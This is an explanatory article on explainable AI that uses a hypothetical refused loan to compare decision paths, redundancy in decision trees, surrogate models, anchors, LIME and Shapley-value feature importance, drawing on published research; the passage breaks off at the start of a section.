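# How decision paths, feature importance, counterfactuals and similar examples explain an AI decision

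## One refused loan and the four ways to explain it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) traces the term back about half a century to expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. Such a program could explain a decision by printing the rules it had applied. Machine learning mostly removed that option, because a learning program derives a model from thousands of past cases, and the model turns the facts about a new case into a decision without anyone writing down the reasons.

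When a model refuses a loan or flags a patient, someone may ask why. The answer usually takes one of four forms: the steps the model followed, the weight of each input, a change that would have altered the outcome, or similar past cases.

An AI decision doesn't always need an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting mail by postal code, where errors do little harm or long testing has given people reason to trust the system. They argue that explanations are needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. A lender may want a fair model but have no formula for fairness, and an explanation then gives someone a chance to notice what the model's objective left out.

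### The loan tree and its vocabulary

A hypothetical bank uses a loan model small enough to print. The model has three inputs, called features: the number of missed payments on record, the debt ratio (the share of income spent repaying debts) and yearly income. It checks up to three conditions in a fixed order.

1. Does the applicant have two or more missed payments? If so, refuse. If not, go to question 2.
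2. Is the debt ratio 40% or less? If so, approve. If not, go to question 3.
3. Is the income at least 50,000? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

Ana has 1 missed payment, a debt ratio of 45% and an income of 42,000. The tree refuses her.

This kind of model is called a decision tree. The three lines above are a global explanation because they describe how the whole model behaves, while a local explanation would cover only Ana's refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kim connect global explanations with scientific understanding and the search for bias, and local explanations with the need to justify one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. A small tree can provide both kinds of explanation. Liao and Varshney point out that one can show a shallow tree whole, highlight the path a case took through it, or trace the other paths to see what would have led to a different outcome.

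*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) calls a model directly interpretable if most of the people who deal with it can understand it as it stands, and also gives a small decision tree as the example. Other models need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. These include neural networks and models that combine the votes of hundreds of trees. Developers often choose them because they tend to predict better, although Liao and Varshney note that directly interpretable models can predict about as well when the data are well structured and the features meaningful.

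One post-hoc method is to train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and to explain the surrogate in its place. Fidelity measures how good the imitation is. If *f* is the original model, *g* the surrogate and there are *n* test cases, then

fidelity = (number of cases *x* for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *n*.

Suppose someone summarizes the bank's tree as a single rule that refuses anyone whose debt ratio is above 40%. The rule and the tree both refuse Ana, and both approve an applicant with a clean record and a ratio of 30%. But the rule refuses an applicant with a clean record, a ratio of 50% and an income of 60,000, whom the tree approves, and it approves an applicant with three missed payments and a ratio of 25%, whom the tree refuses. The rule agrees with the tree in two of the four cases, so its fidelity on this tiny sample is 50%.

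The surrogate can mislead even when it agrees with the model. The one-line rule gets Ana's outcome right but leaves out her income. Some researchers therefore use "fidelity" more strictly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as another name for correctness or faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning inside the model. The paper adds that no single way of measuring fidelity works in every setting. A worked example in *MetaExplainer* (2025), a system that picks a type of explanation to suit the user's question, relies on rules with a fidelity of only 0.4.

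*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares surrogates to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but wrong at very large and very small scales, and is safe to use only for someone who knows where it fails. A loan applicant who receives a simplified model usually does not know where that model fails.

### Four explanations of one refusal

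Ana's tree needs no surrogate, so anyone can check the following explanations against the three questions.

| Kind of explanation | Question | Answer in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | How did the model reach the decision? | Ana has fewer than two missed payments, so the tree went on to her debt ratio. That is above 40%, so it went on to her income, which is below 50,000, and refused her. |
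| Feature importance | What weighed most? | Her debt ratio and her income pushed the decision towards refusal. Her payment record pushed it towards approval. |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have changed the decision? | With an income of 50,000 and everything else the same, the tree would have approved her. |
| Similar-example explanation | What happened to others? | An earlier applicant had 1 missed payment, a debt ratio of 47% and an income of 40,000, and the tree refused him too. |

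A decision path is the ordered list of tests that led a case to its outcome. Feature importance, in its full form, gives each feature a number for how far it moved the decision toward approval or refusal. The sizes of Ana's numbers depend on which other applicants the calculation compares her with. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. A similar-example explanation, which some writers call case-based or precedent-based, shows past cases and their outcomes.

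All four kinds of explanation appear in published research. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a loan-approval task with eleven features. Participants could call up the decision path, a ranking of features and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, along with two other tools. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) includes a case-based explanation for Sarah, a fictional driver who did not get the cheapest insurance. It described an earlier customer of similar age, mileage and night driving, who went on to have an accident within the year. The outcome in Sarah's explanation is what later happened to that customer, whereas the outcome in Ana's table is the model's decision.

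Similar examples and counterfactual examples have nearly the same definition. *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) defines a similar example as the case closest to the one in question, whatever the model predicts for it, and a counterfactual example as the closest case for which the model predicts something else. Because the prediction differs, the applicant can use a counterfactual as advice on what to change, rather than just as a precedent.

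People do not always notice which question an explanation answers. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an imaginary credit applicant, Alex, whom a model had given a score of 31. They saw three explanations, one at a time: feature importance, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score changes as a single feature varies. After each one, they answered the same four questions: which three features had the biggest impact, whether Alex's current value on a given feature helped or hurt, whether a higher value on it would raise or lower the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

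No single explanation supported answers to all four questions. Feature importance answers the first two but leaves the third open, because knowing that a value counts against someone doesn't show what a higher value would do. The counterfactual answers only the last. Even so, seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important ones. Ana's case shows why that doesn't follow. An income of 50,000 would have got her the loan, but so would a debt ratio of 40%, so a counterfactual that mentions only income doesn't show that income counted for more.

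### How researchers test understanding

A three-question tree looks easy to read. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the field judged interpretability by impressions like this, and they proposed testing it with tasks that a person can get right or wrong.

In forward simulation, a person receives a case and an explanation and predicts what the model will decide, whether or not the decision is a good one. Someone who has followed the loan tree should predict approval for an applicant with no missed payments, a debt ratio of 50% and an income of 55,000. A decision path that ends in the word "refuse" reveals the answer, so an experimenter has to cut the last step or ask about a different case. In Baer and colleagues' version, participants first worked through 20 practice cases with feedback on what the AI had decided, then 20 more without feedback, and only the second 20 counted.

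The term "counterfactual simulation" covers two different tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim, and later *Rules or Weights?* (2026), ask the person to find a change that produces a different decision. For Ana, "bring the debt ratio down to 40%" is a correct answer. Other experimenters supply the change and ask for its effect. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), which used made-up aliens so that outside knowledge could not help, participants judged whether altering one observation would alter the result. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) likewise has people predict the model's output on a changed input. For Ana, the question could be what happens if her income rises to 48,000, and the correct answer is that the tree still refuses her. Finding a change is generally harder than judging one, because the person has to search through several possibilities, so scores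 from the two tasks are not interchangeable.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how much more accurately people predict a language model's answers when they see its explanation. Participants see the model's answer to one question and predict its answer to a follow-up, first without the explanation and then with it.

In a third test, people name the decisive factor. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which participants picked the most and the least influential feature from a list. Such answers are hard to score. Ana's debt ratio and income both missed their thresholds, and meeting either one would have brought approval, so which was more influential depends on how influence is measured. A study by He and colleagues used the ranking from SHAP, a common method of calculating feature importance,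 and compared it with the three features that participants said had most influenced their own decisions. The score therefore partly measures whether people and the model rely on the same features.

The fourth test is spotting a wrong decision, and a decision can be wrong in two ways. If the bank's software approved someone with two missed payments, it would have misapplied the tree, and anyone who had the tree could catch the error. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* includes a task of this sort, called verification. If Ana would in fact have repaid every instalment, the software applied the tree correctly but the decision was still wrong, and a person would need to know something about borrowers to catch it. Participants in *Why not both?* (2023) had the harder task of looking at a case and the model's prediction and judging whether the prediction was correct.

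Lastly, researchers can ask people how well they think they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls this subjective understanding and contrasts it with objective understanding, which researchers test with a task. They mostly measure subjective understanding with a questionnaire after the task.

Some of these measures are more demanding than others. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations made to groups, participants without any explanation took on average 37 seconds to judge whether a recommendation was an error, 52 to predict one and 113 to solve a counterfactual task. The measures can also give conflicting results. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. A claim that one format is "easier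 to understand" is therefore incomplete without the test used to measure understanding.

### Who asks, and for what

Ana represents the people affected by a decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that such a person is likely to ask whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time. Arya and colleagues' fictional refused applicant, Bob, wants a few factors that he could change. The 19 people in Binns and colleagues' laboratory study reacted similarly. One was content with a refusal because the explanation showed what could change the outcome, a higher income or a smaller loan, while another objected that statistics about women in general offered "no information you can do anything with". For these purposes, the most important test of an explanation is whether it identifies a change the person can make. Ana may be able to pay down debt, but she cannot undo a missed payment.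 Her question about fairness is harder to answer with a single local explanation because the answer depends on how the bank treats everybody else.

A loan officer who uses the model's advice must instead decide when to overrule it. In Arya and colleagues' scenario, the officer checks a recommendation to approve one customer, Alice, by looking at similar customers whom the bank also approved. Liao and Varshney stress that the officer must not only predict the model's output but also judge whether its reasoning is flawed. Such a user's needs can also change over time. A doctor with a new risk-assessment tool will first want an overview of the system, and later the reasons behind one patient's score.

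Developers want to find and fix faults. If Ana would have repaid the loan she was refused, a developer would next check how many other applicants the 50,000 threshold wrongly excludes, and whether the model does worse in that region than elsewhere. Liao and Varshney report that debugging tends to require explanations of the whole model, of groups of cases and of individual cases. Bank executives and regulators also look at the model as a whole, but are less interested in repairing it. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors look for a degree of formality and accountability that can conflict with the simplicity end users prefer.

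## What a decision path states, and when it is longer than it needs to be

Ana's decision path has three tests, but two would have been enough to refuse her. The tree refuses applicants with a debt ratio above 40% and an income below 50,000, whether they have missed no payments or ten. The path includes the test of Ana's payment record but doesn't show that the result made no difference.

### The path as a rule

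Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, define a path as a conjunction, meaning a list of conditions that must all hold. Suppose a path tests features 1 to *k* and allows the set of values *S*ᵢ for feature *i*. If *f* is the tree and *c* is the outcome at the end of the path, then for every possible case *x*:

if *x*₁ is in *S*₁ and *x*₂ is in *S*₂ and … and *x*ₖ is in *S*ₖ, then *f*(*x*) = *c*.

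For Ana, this becomes:

if missed payments < 2 and debt ratio > 40% and income < 50,000, then refuse.

A path may test the same feature more than once. *S*ᵢ then contains only the values that pass every test, so "income at least 20,000" followed by "income below 50,000" becomes the single range "income at least 20,000 and below 50,000".

In a well-formed tree, each case fits exactly one path and each path fits at least one possible case. Izza and colleagues point out that published trees sometimes break these conditions. Some learning tools have produced paths whose tests contradict each other, and some well-known trees have dead ends, where a case matches no path.

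Paths resemble several other kinds of rule, including the rule list, a sequence of "if" and "else if" statements in which the first rule that applies decides the case. The bank's three questions form a rule list, because a "yes" to any of them decides the case and a last line refuses everyone who is left. Ana answers "no" to all three, so the last line refuses her. That line has no condition of its own, so she can only understand it by reading all the lines above it, whereas a path includes those conditions.

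In an unordered rule set, each rule applies independently of the others. The bank's two rules for refusal would be "two or more missed payments" and "a debt ratio above 40% and an income below 50,000". One applicant can satisfy both rules, but can follow only one path through a tree. If overlapping rules lead to different outcomes, the designer needs a way to choose between them.

An anchor is a rule about one decision, and the model that made the decision doesn't have to contain any rules. The anchor only has to hold with high probability, while a decision path always holds.

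### What was enough, and what would have had to differ

A sufficient reason, which Izza and colleagues call an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. For a case *v*, a set of features *X* is sufficient if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every case *x* that has the same values as *v* on the features in *X*. The set is minimal if removing any one feature leaves a set that is not sufficient.

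Ana's debt ratio and income pass this test. With both fixed, the tree refuses her whatever her payment record. Both belong in the reason, because changing only her income to 60,000, or only her debt ratio to 30%, would get her approved.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can change the decision. The decision about Ana has two, her debt ratio alone and her income alone. A counterfactual explanation also gives the new value that would change the decision.

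Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could change the decision while keeping the whole sufficient reason fixed, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient reason.

The link matters most when a decision has more than one reason. Omar has three missed payments, a debt ratio of 45% and an income of 42,000. His path contains a single test, "two or more missed payments", so it can't be any shorter. But his debt ratio and income together are a second sufficient reason, which his path doesn't include. His contrastive explanations therefore have two features each, either his payment record and debt ratio or his payment record and income. If Omar read only his path, he would expect a clean record to get him the loan, but he would then be in Ana's position and still be refused because of his debt ratio and income.

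Izza and colleagues mostly study reasons that use only the features on the path. They state these reasons with the path's ranges rather than the applicant's exact values, because "debt ratio above 40% and income below 50,000" is more informative than "debt ratio 45% and income 42,000". They argue that reasons from outside the path give little insight into why the tree treats everyone on that path alike. This approach suits someone studying the tree, but it would give Omar the wrong idea of what to fix.

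### How much longer a path can be

Suppose a bank refuses any applicant who has at least one of 20 warning flags on file. A decision tree for this rule tests one flag at a time. If the flag is present, the path ends in refusal. If it is absent, the tree tests the next one. Whatever the order, an applicant could have only the last flag. That applicant's path would list 19 absent flags and one present flag, although the present flag alone is enough for refusal.

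Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of flags *m*. Every tree that classifies all possible cases correctly has a path with *m* tests for which a single feature is a sufficient reason. The gap between path and reason therefore grows with *m*, without limit. This is true of even the smallest such tree, so a better training algorithm cannot remove the problem.

The extra tests arise because a tree has to send each case down only one path. "Two or more missed payments" and "a high debt ratio and a low income" are each a sufficient reason for refusal, and Omar meets both. The bank's tree keeps people like him off Ana's path by adding the test "fewer than two missed payments" to it.

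If the tree tested the debt ratio first, and then income when the ratio is high, Ana's path would contain only the two tests that matter. But the tree would still have to test for missed payments further down. To make the same decisions as before, it would need five paths, and three of them would contain a redundant test. Every tree for this lending policy has some redundancy, because the two reasons for refusal overlap and the policy needs both.

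Some trees have no redundancy. For example, if a tree checks only savings for existing customers and only income for new ones, every test on every path is necessary. Izza and colleagues show that a tree has no redundancy only if its paths form a set of rules that don't overlap and contain no unnecessary conditions. They argue that few functions allow this, so such trees should be very rare in practice.

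They checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and found at least one redundant path in every tree. The share of redundant paths in a tree ranged from 11% to 80%. One of the textbook trees predicts whether someone will read or skip a post, based on its length, thread and author. It has the same shape as the bank's tree, and two of the four paths in each are redundant.

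They also trained trees on dozens of public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI, which is marketed as producing readable trees, and ITI, an older research tool. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. An earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), gives the detailed ITI results. On a lending dataset, 73% of the paths in the Interpretable AI tree were redundant, and those paths covered 80% of all possible combinations of inputs. Real applicants aren't spread evenly over the possible combinations, so the share who would receive a redundant path could be higher or lower than 80%.

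The number of unnecessary features was often modest. In the redundant paths of both lending trees, about a quarter of the features were unnecessary on average. Paths in deep trees had far more. In an ITI tree for a thyroid dataset, one path had length 40, but its sufficient reasons contained only five or six features. Some of that length probably comes from repeated tests, since ITI trees often test the same feature several times on one path.

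Some newer algorithms search for the best possible small tree instead of building it one question at a time. In the published examples from two such programs, OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of paths still contained unnecessary tests. An OSDT tree for tic-tac-toe positions had a path with five tests, of which only two were necessary.

### Removing the redundant tests

Redundancy is easy to remove once the tree is known. Izza and colleagues give an algorithm that tries to free each feature on a path, meaning that it lets the feature take any value, and checks whether the outcome could then change:

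1. Free every feature that the path does not test.
2. Pick a feature on the path and free it too.
3. Go through the tree from the first question. Where a question concerns a free feature, follow every branch. Where it concerns a fixed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
4. If this search reaches a different outcome, fix the feature again. If it does not, leave the feature free.
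5. Repeat from step 2 for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

In Ana's case, the algorithm might start by freeing missed payments, which means letting them take any value. One branch of the first question then leads directly to refusal, and the other leads to refusal through her high debt ratio and low income. Neither leads to approval, so missed payments stay free. Next, the algorithm frees the debt ratio, finds that approval is now possible at the second question, and fixes the ratio again. Freeing income makes approval possible at the third question, so the algorithm fixes income again too. The final explanation contains only her debt ratio and income.

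The time needed to remove redundancy from one path grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. In the experiments, removing it from a whole Interpretable AI tree took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. The result is minimal, meaning that nothing more can be removed, but it is not necessarily the shortest sufficient reason. When a case has several sufficient reasons, the order in which the algorithm tries the features determines which one it finds, and finding the shortest is computationally hard.

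Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their conclusion depends largely on that definition. Ana's three-test path accurately records what the tree did, and the extra test in it is true, but the full path could still mislead her. If a refusal letter lists "fewer than two missed payments" among the grounds, she may reasonably think that her one missed payment counted against her. To explain the refusal to her, the bank should send the two-feature reason and keep the full path for anyone who needs to check the software.

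### Trees that imitate another model

All of this assumes that the model really is a tree. If the bank used a neural network, there would be no path to report, and it might train a surrogate tree instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give a method that Craven and Shavlik published in 1996 as an example of this approach. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of cases, usually past applications, perhaps with some artificial ones.
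2. Run the complex model on each case and record its decision.
3. Train a tree to predict those decisions, and limit its depth so that people can read it.
4. Measure fidelity on cases that the tree did not see during training.

Steps 2 to 4 don't use whether past applicants repaid their loans, because the tree is learning to predict the model's decisions rather than whether applicants repay.

Fidelity is an average over all the test applicants, so it can be high even if the surrogate is unreliable on a particular path. Suppose a surrogate has a fidelity of 90% on 1,000 test applicants, but 50 of them share a path on which it agrees with the model only 25 times. For those 50, the path would match the model's decision no more often than a coin toss. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that even a uniform 90% is too low, because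 nobody can trust a set of explanations if a tenth of them are wrong.

The bank can catch some of these errors by running both models on each applicant and withholding the path when they disagree, but this check misses paths that reach the right outcome through the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could imitate COMPAS closely by using race even if COMPAS doesn't. A sufficient reason computed from a surrogate has the same weakness, because its guarantee applies only to the surrogate.

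Learned trees are also unstable. The usual learning programs are greedy, meaning they choose the available test that best separates the outcomes, then repeat the process within each branch. Suppose a test on missed payments separates the bank's past cases only slightly better than a test on the debt ratio. A few new records could reverse that order and make the debt ratio the first test. Each branch would then start with a different group of applicants, and every path below could change.

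A tree's paths can change even when its decisions hardly do. The reordered version of the bank's tree makes the same decisions as the original but gives Ana a path with two tests instead of three. Her sufficient reason is the same in both versions because it depends on the tree's decisions, not on the order of its tests. But it would change if a new tree split incomes at 48,000 instead of 50,000. This is a particular problem for a surrogate, because the bank could refit the tree on a new sample and give Ana a different explanation of a decision by a model that had not changed.

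### Anchors

An anchor avoids the global average by testing one rule around one case. Ribeiro and colleagues start with a case *x*, a model *f* and a way of producing altered versions of *x*. For loan data and similar tables, they keep the features in the rule within the rule's limits and take the other values from real cases. A rule *A* that holds for *x* then has two scores:

precision(*A*) = the share of altered cases satisfying *A* that receive the same decision as *x*

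coverage(*A*) = the share of all altered cases that satisfy *A*.

The rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, 95% in the experiments. No one can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so the method estimates it from samples and accepts a rule only when it is very likely to meet the threshold. *MAnchors* (2025), which presents a faster version of the method, describes the goal as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet the threshold.

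The search begins with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It draws more samples for candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart, keeps the ten best and extends each with another condition. Finally, it returns the qualifying rule with the widest coverage it has found. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

They applied it to a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. One anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less, which predicted a bad loan. Another was a score between 649 and 699 with a loan between $5,400 and $10,000, which predicted a good one.

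The 5% of exceptions can matter a great deal to an applicant. Suppose 96 of every 100 sampled applicants with a debt ratio above 40% also have a low income or two missed payments. The rule "debt ratio above 40%" then has a precision of 96% and qualifies as an anchor for Ana's refusal. The search would select it over the exact two-feature reason because it covers more people. Ana would then not learn that an income of 50,000 would have got her the loan. If the sample contained more high earners, the precision would fall and the search would add income to the rule.

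*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) proposes a stricter rule than an anchor. An anchor needs to be reliable only on average over the cases it covers, while the stricter rule requires a stable prediction for every observation it covers. It also uses the original distribution of the data instead of artificially altered cases. According to the paper, the search for anchors relies on shortcuts, so it may miss the shortest rule.

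Anchors also become long near the point where a model's decision changes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose probability of earning more than $50,000 was 57%, according to a model. Almost any change to his details reversed the prediction, so his anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age, sex and occupation. Such a rule applies to almost nobody else and mainly shows that the case was close. Yet borderline applicants often have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

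Ribeiro and colleagues also compared anchors with LIME in a test with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. LIME gives each feature a weight in a simple formula that approximates the model near one case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the methods as two ends of the same family, with anchors producing a local rule and LIME a local linear model. The students predicted the model's decision on new cases or answered "I don't know".

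On the income data, after one explanation, students with anchors were right every time they made a prediction, while students with LIME were right 68% of the time. Those with anchors also took less than half as long. But they made a prediction for only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for LIME. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 43% correct answers across all cases with anchors and 61% with LIME. Anchors mainly helped people recognize when an explanation did not apply. On data about released prisoners, though, both groups were right about 98% of the time after one explanation.

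### Whether to use a readable model in the first place

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should not build a model that needs a surrogate or an anchor to explain it. Such an explanation is wrong somewhere unless it matches the black box perfectly, in which case it could replace the black box. A readable model avoids this problem because the model itself is the explanation.

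This argument works best against surrogates, which try to replace the whole model. A sufficient reason for one decision could be exactly right about a neural network without reproducing the rest of it. But Izza and colleagues note that computing such reasons is hard for several kinds of model, though fast for decision trees. Their results therefore support part of Rudin's case, even though the researchers dispute that trees explain themselves. A tree's paths often need trimming, but a computer can trim them exactly and almost instantly.

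Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. Her main example is again COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 factors has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

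CORELS does not build its list greedily. It looks for the rule list that minimizes

share of training cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules,

where *λ* sets the price of an extra rule. At *λ* = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin says that greedy methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy, so a poor result from an old tree-learning program says little about how good a small model can be. Solving the problem properly is computationally hard, though CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

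Rudin also argues from how people use models in practice. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions by much more. Rudin accepts that readable models take more time and expertise to build, and that deep learning has a large advantage in tasks such as computer vision. Her claim is about tables of meaningful features, the kind of data a lender has.

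The usual reply is that small trees are still not the best models for such tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that combining many trees greatly improves performance but makes the model harder to read, and that boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Small trees are particularly poor at predicting outcomes that depend on a count. If a bank refuses anyone with at least four of ten minor problems, a tree has to branch through the combinations because it cannot add up the problems. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) includes a standard test problem with a counting rule and describes it as the hardest for a small tree.

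Recent comparisons do not settle whether readable models are less accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets, 79 of which involved sorting cases into two classes, as a loan decision does. On those 79, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which methods would do well. That is a reason to try several readable models before giving up on them. But the study compares readable models only with each other, so it does not show how much less accurate a small tree is than a boosted ensemble. Billa and colleagues cite work by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but that work focused on generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and have no decision paths.

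*XNNTab* (2025) compares a neural network designed to be interpretable with both older interpretable models and black boxes. The network beat the older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets. It matched all the black-box baselines on two datasets and fell slightly below random forests and XGBoost, a popular boosting program, on another. These results suggest that an interpretable model can come close to the best ones, but also that the older interpretable models did lose some accuracy. The model that closed most of that gap was a neural network, not a small tree.

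A tree's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. In Izza and colleagues' experiments, the Interpretable AI tree for lending had 23 paths and was right 73% of the time on new cases, while the ITI tree had 254 paths and was right 65% of the time. On a spam dataset, the larger ITI tree was more accurate, at 91% against 75%. The two programs also learn differently, so size is not the only possible cause of the differences in accuracy.

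A lender therefore has to measure the loss in accuracy on its own data. Rudin proposes requiring any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. If the black box is two percentage points more accurate, it makes 20 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. But if its surrogate tree has a fidelity of 90%, 100 of those 1,000 applicants would get a path that ends in a different outcome from the black box's decision. A wrong decision usually does more harm than a wrong explanation, but an applicant with a wrong explanation may be unable to show that the decision was a mistake.

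A lender can also decide some cases with a readable tree and pass the rest to a black box, such as a forest of 100 trees. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* describes models of this kind. Applicants whose cases are decided by the readable tree can receive an exact path, but the others need a different kind of explanation.

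## Feature importance and what its numbers leave out

Feature importance works for any model, including a neural network or a forest of 100 trees, which has no single decision path. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) call feature importance by far the most popular way to explain a single prediction. The numbers from its two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, mean different things.

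### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published it in 2016, two years before anchors. It fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case:

1. Create many new cases by altering the original one.
2. Run the model on each new case and record the output.
3. Give each case a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original.
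4. Find the linear formula that best matches the recorded outputs, counting errors on close cases more heavily.

If *f* is the model and *z* is one of the new cases, the linear formula is

*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

and LIME chooses the numbers *w* that minimize

the sum over all *z* of closeness(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

usually with a penalty that keeps the numbers small. The importance of feature *j* is *w*ⱼ, which is a slope: it estimates how fast the output changes as the feature changes.

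LIME's explanation depends on which applicants count as close to Ana. Suppose it only creates applicants with no more than one missed payment, debt ratios between 43% and 47% and incomes between 40,000 and 44,000. The bank's tree refuses all of them, so every slope is zero, as if no feature had mattered to Ana's refusal.

A wider neighbourhood gives a more informative answer. Each of the tree's three tests has two possible results, which makes eight combinations. Let *z*ⱼ be 1 if a case has the same result as Ana on test *j* and 0 if it doesn't, count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and leave out the penalty. If each difference from Ana halves a case's weight, the best linear formula has a coefficient of +5/9 for her payment record and −4/9 each for her debt ratio and income. Her payment record is then the most important feature, although changing it could not have got her the loan. If each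 difference instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the order reverses even though the model and Ana's details are the same, with the payment record at about +0.17 and the other two features at about −0.83 each.

### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, doesn't require choosing a neighbourhood. It uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.

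Imagine someone who knows the bank's tree but nothing about Ana. If the eight combinations are equally likely, their best estimate of her output is 3/8, because the tree approves three of the eight. They then learn her test results one at a time. Once they know she has fewer than two missed payments, the estimate rises to 3/4, because the tree approves three of the four remaining combinations. Her high debt ratio lowers it to 1/2, and her low income lowers it to 0, which is the tree's actual output.

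The size of each step depends on the order. If her income comes first, it lowers the estimate by only 1/8. The Shapley value of a feature is its average step over all possible orders, and three features have six:

| Order | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, debt, income | +3/8 | −2/8 | −4/8 |
| Payments, income, debt | +3/8 | −4/8 | −2/8 |
| Debt, payments, income | +2/8 | −1/8 | −4/8 |
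| Debt, income, payments | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 |
| Income, payments, debt | +2/8 | −4/8 | −1/8 |
| Income, debt, payments | 0 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
| Average | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

The three averages add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is exactly the difference between Ana's output of 0 and the average of 3/8.

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature *j*. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output over all cases that share the applicant's values on the set of features *S*. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

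*φ*ⱼ = the sum, over all sets *S* that do not contain *j*, of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j* added) − *v*(*S*) ].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*, and the second is the step that *j* then causes. For Ana's income and an empty *S*, the share is 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3 and the step is 1/4 − 3/8 = −1/8.

Twelve features can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so the SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, report that in their earlier experiments the software's results had little or no correlation with the exact values. The rest of this section uses exact values for Ana, so the problems below are not estimation errors.

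### What Ana's numbers leave out

Ana's numbers are a fair summary of what counted for and against her, but she cannot work out from them what would have got her the loan.

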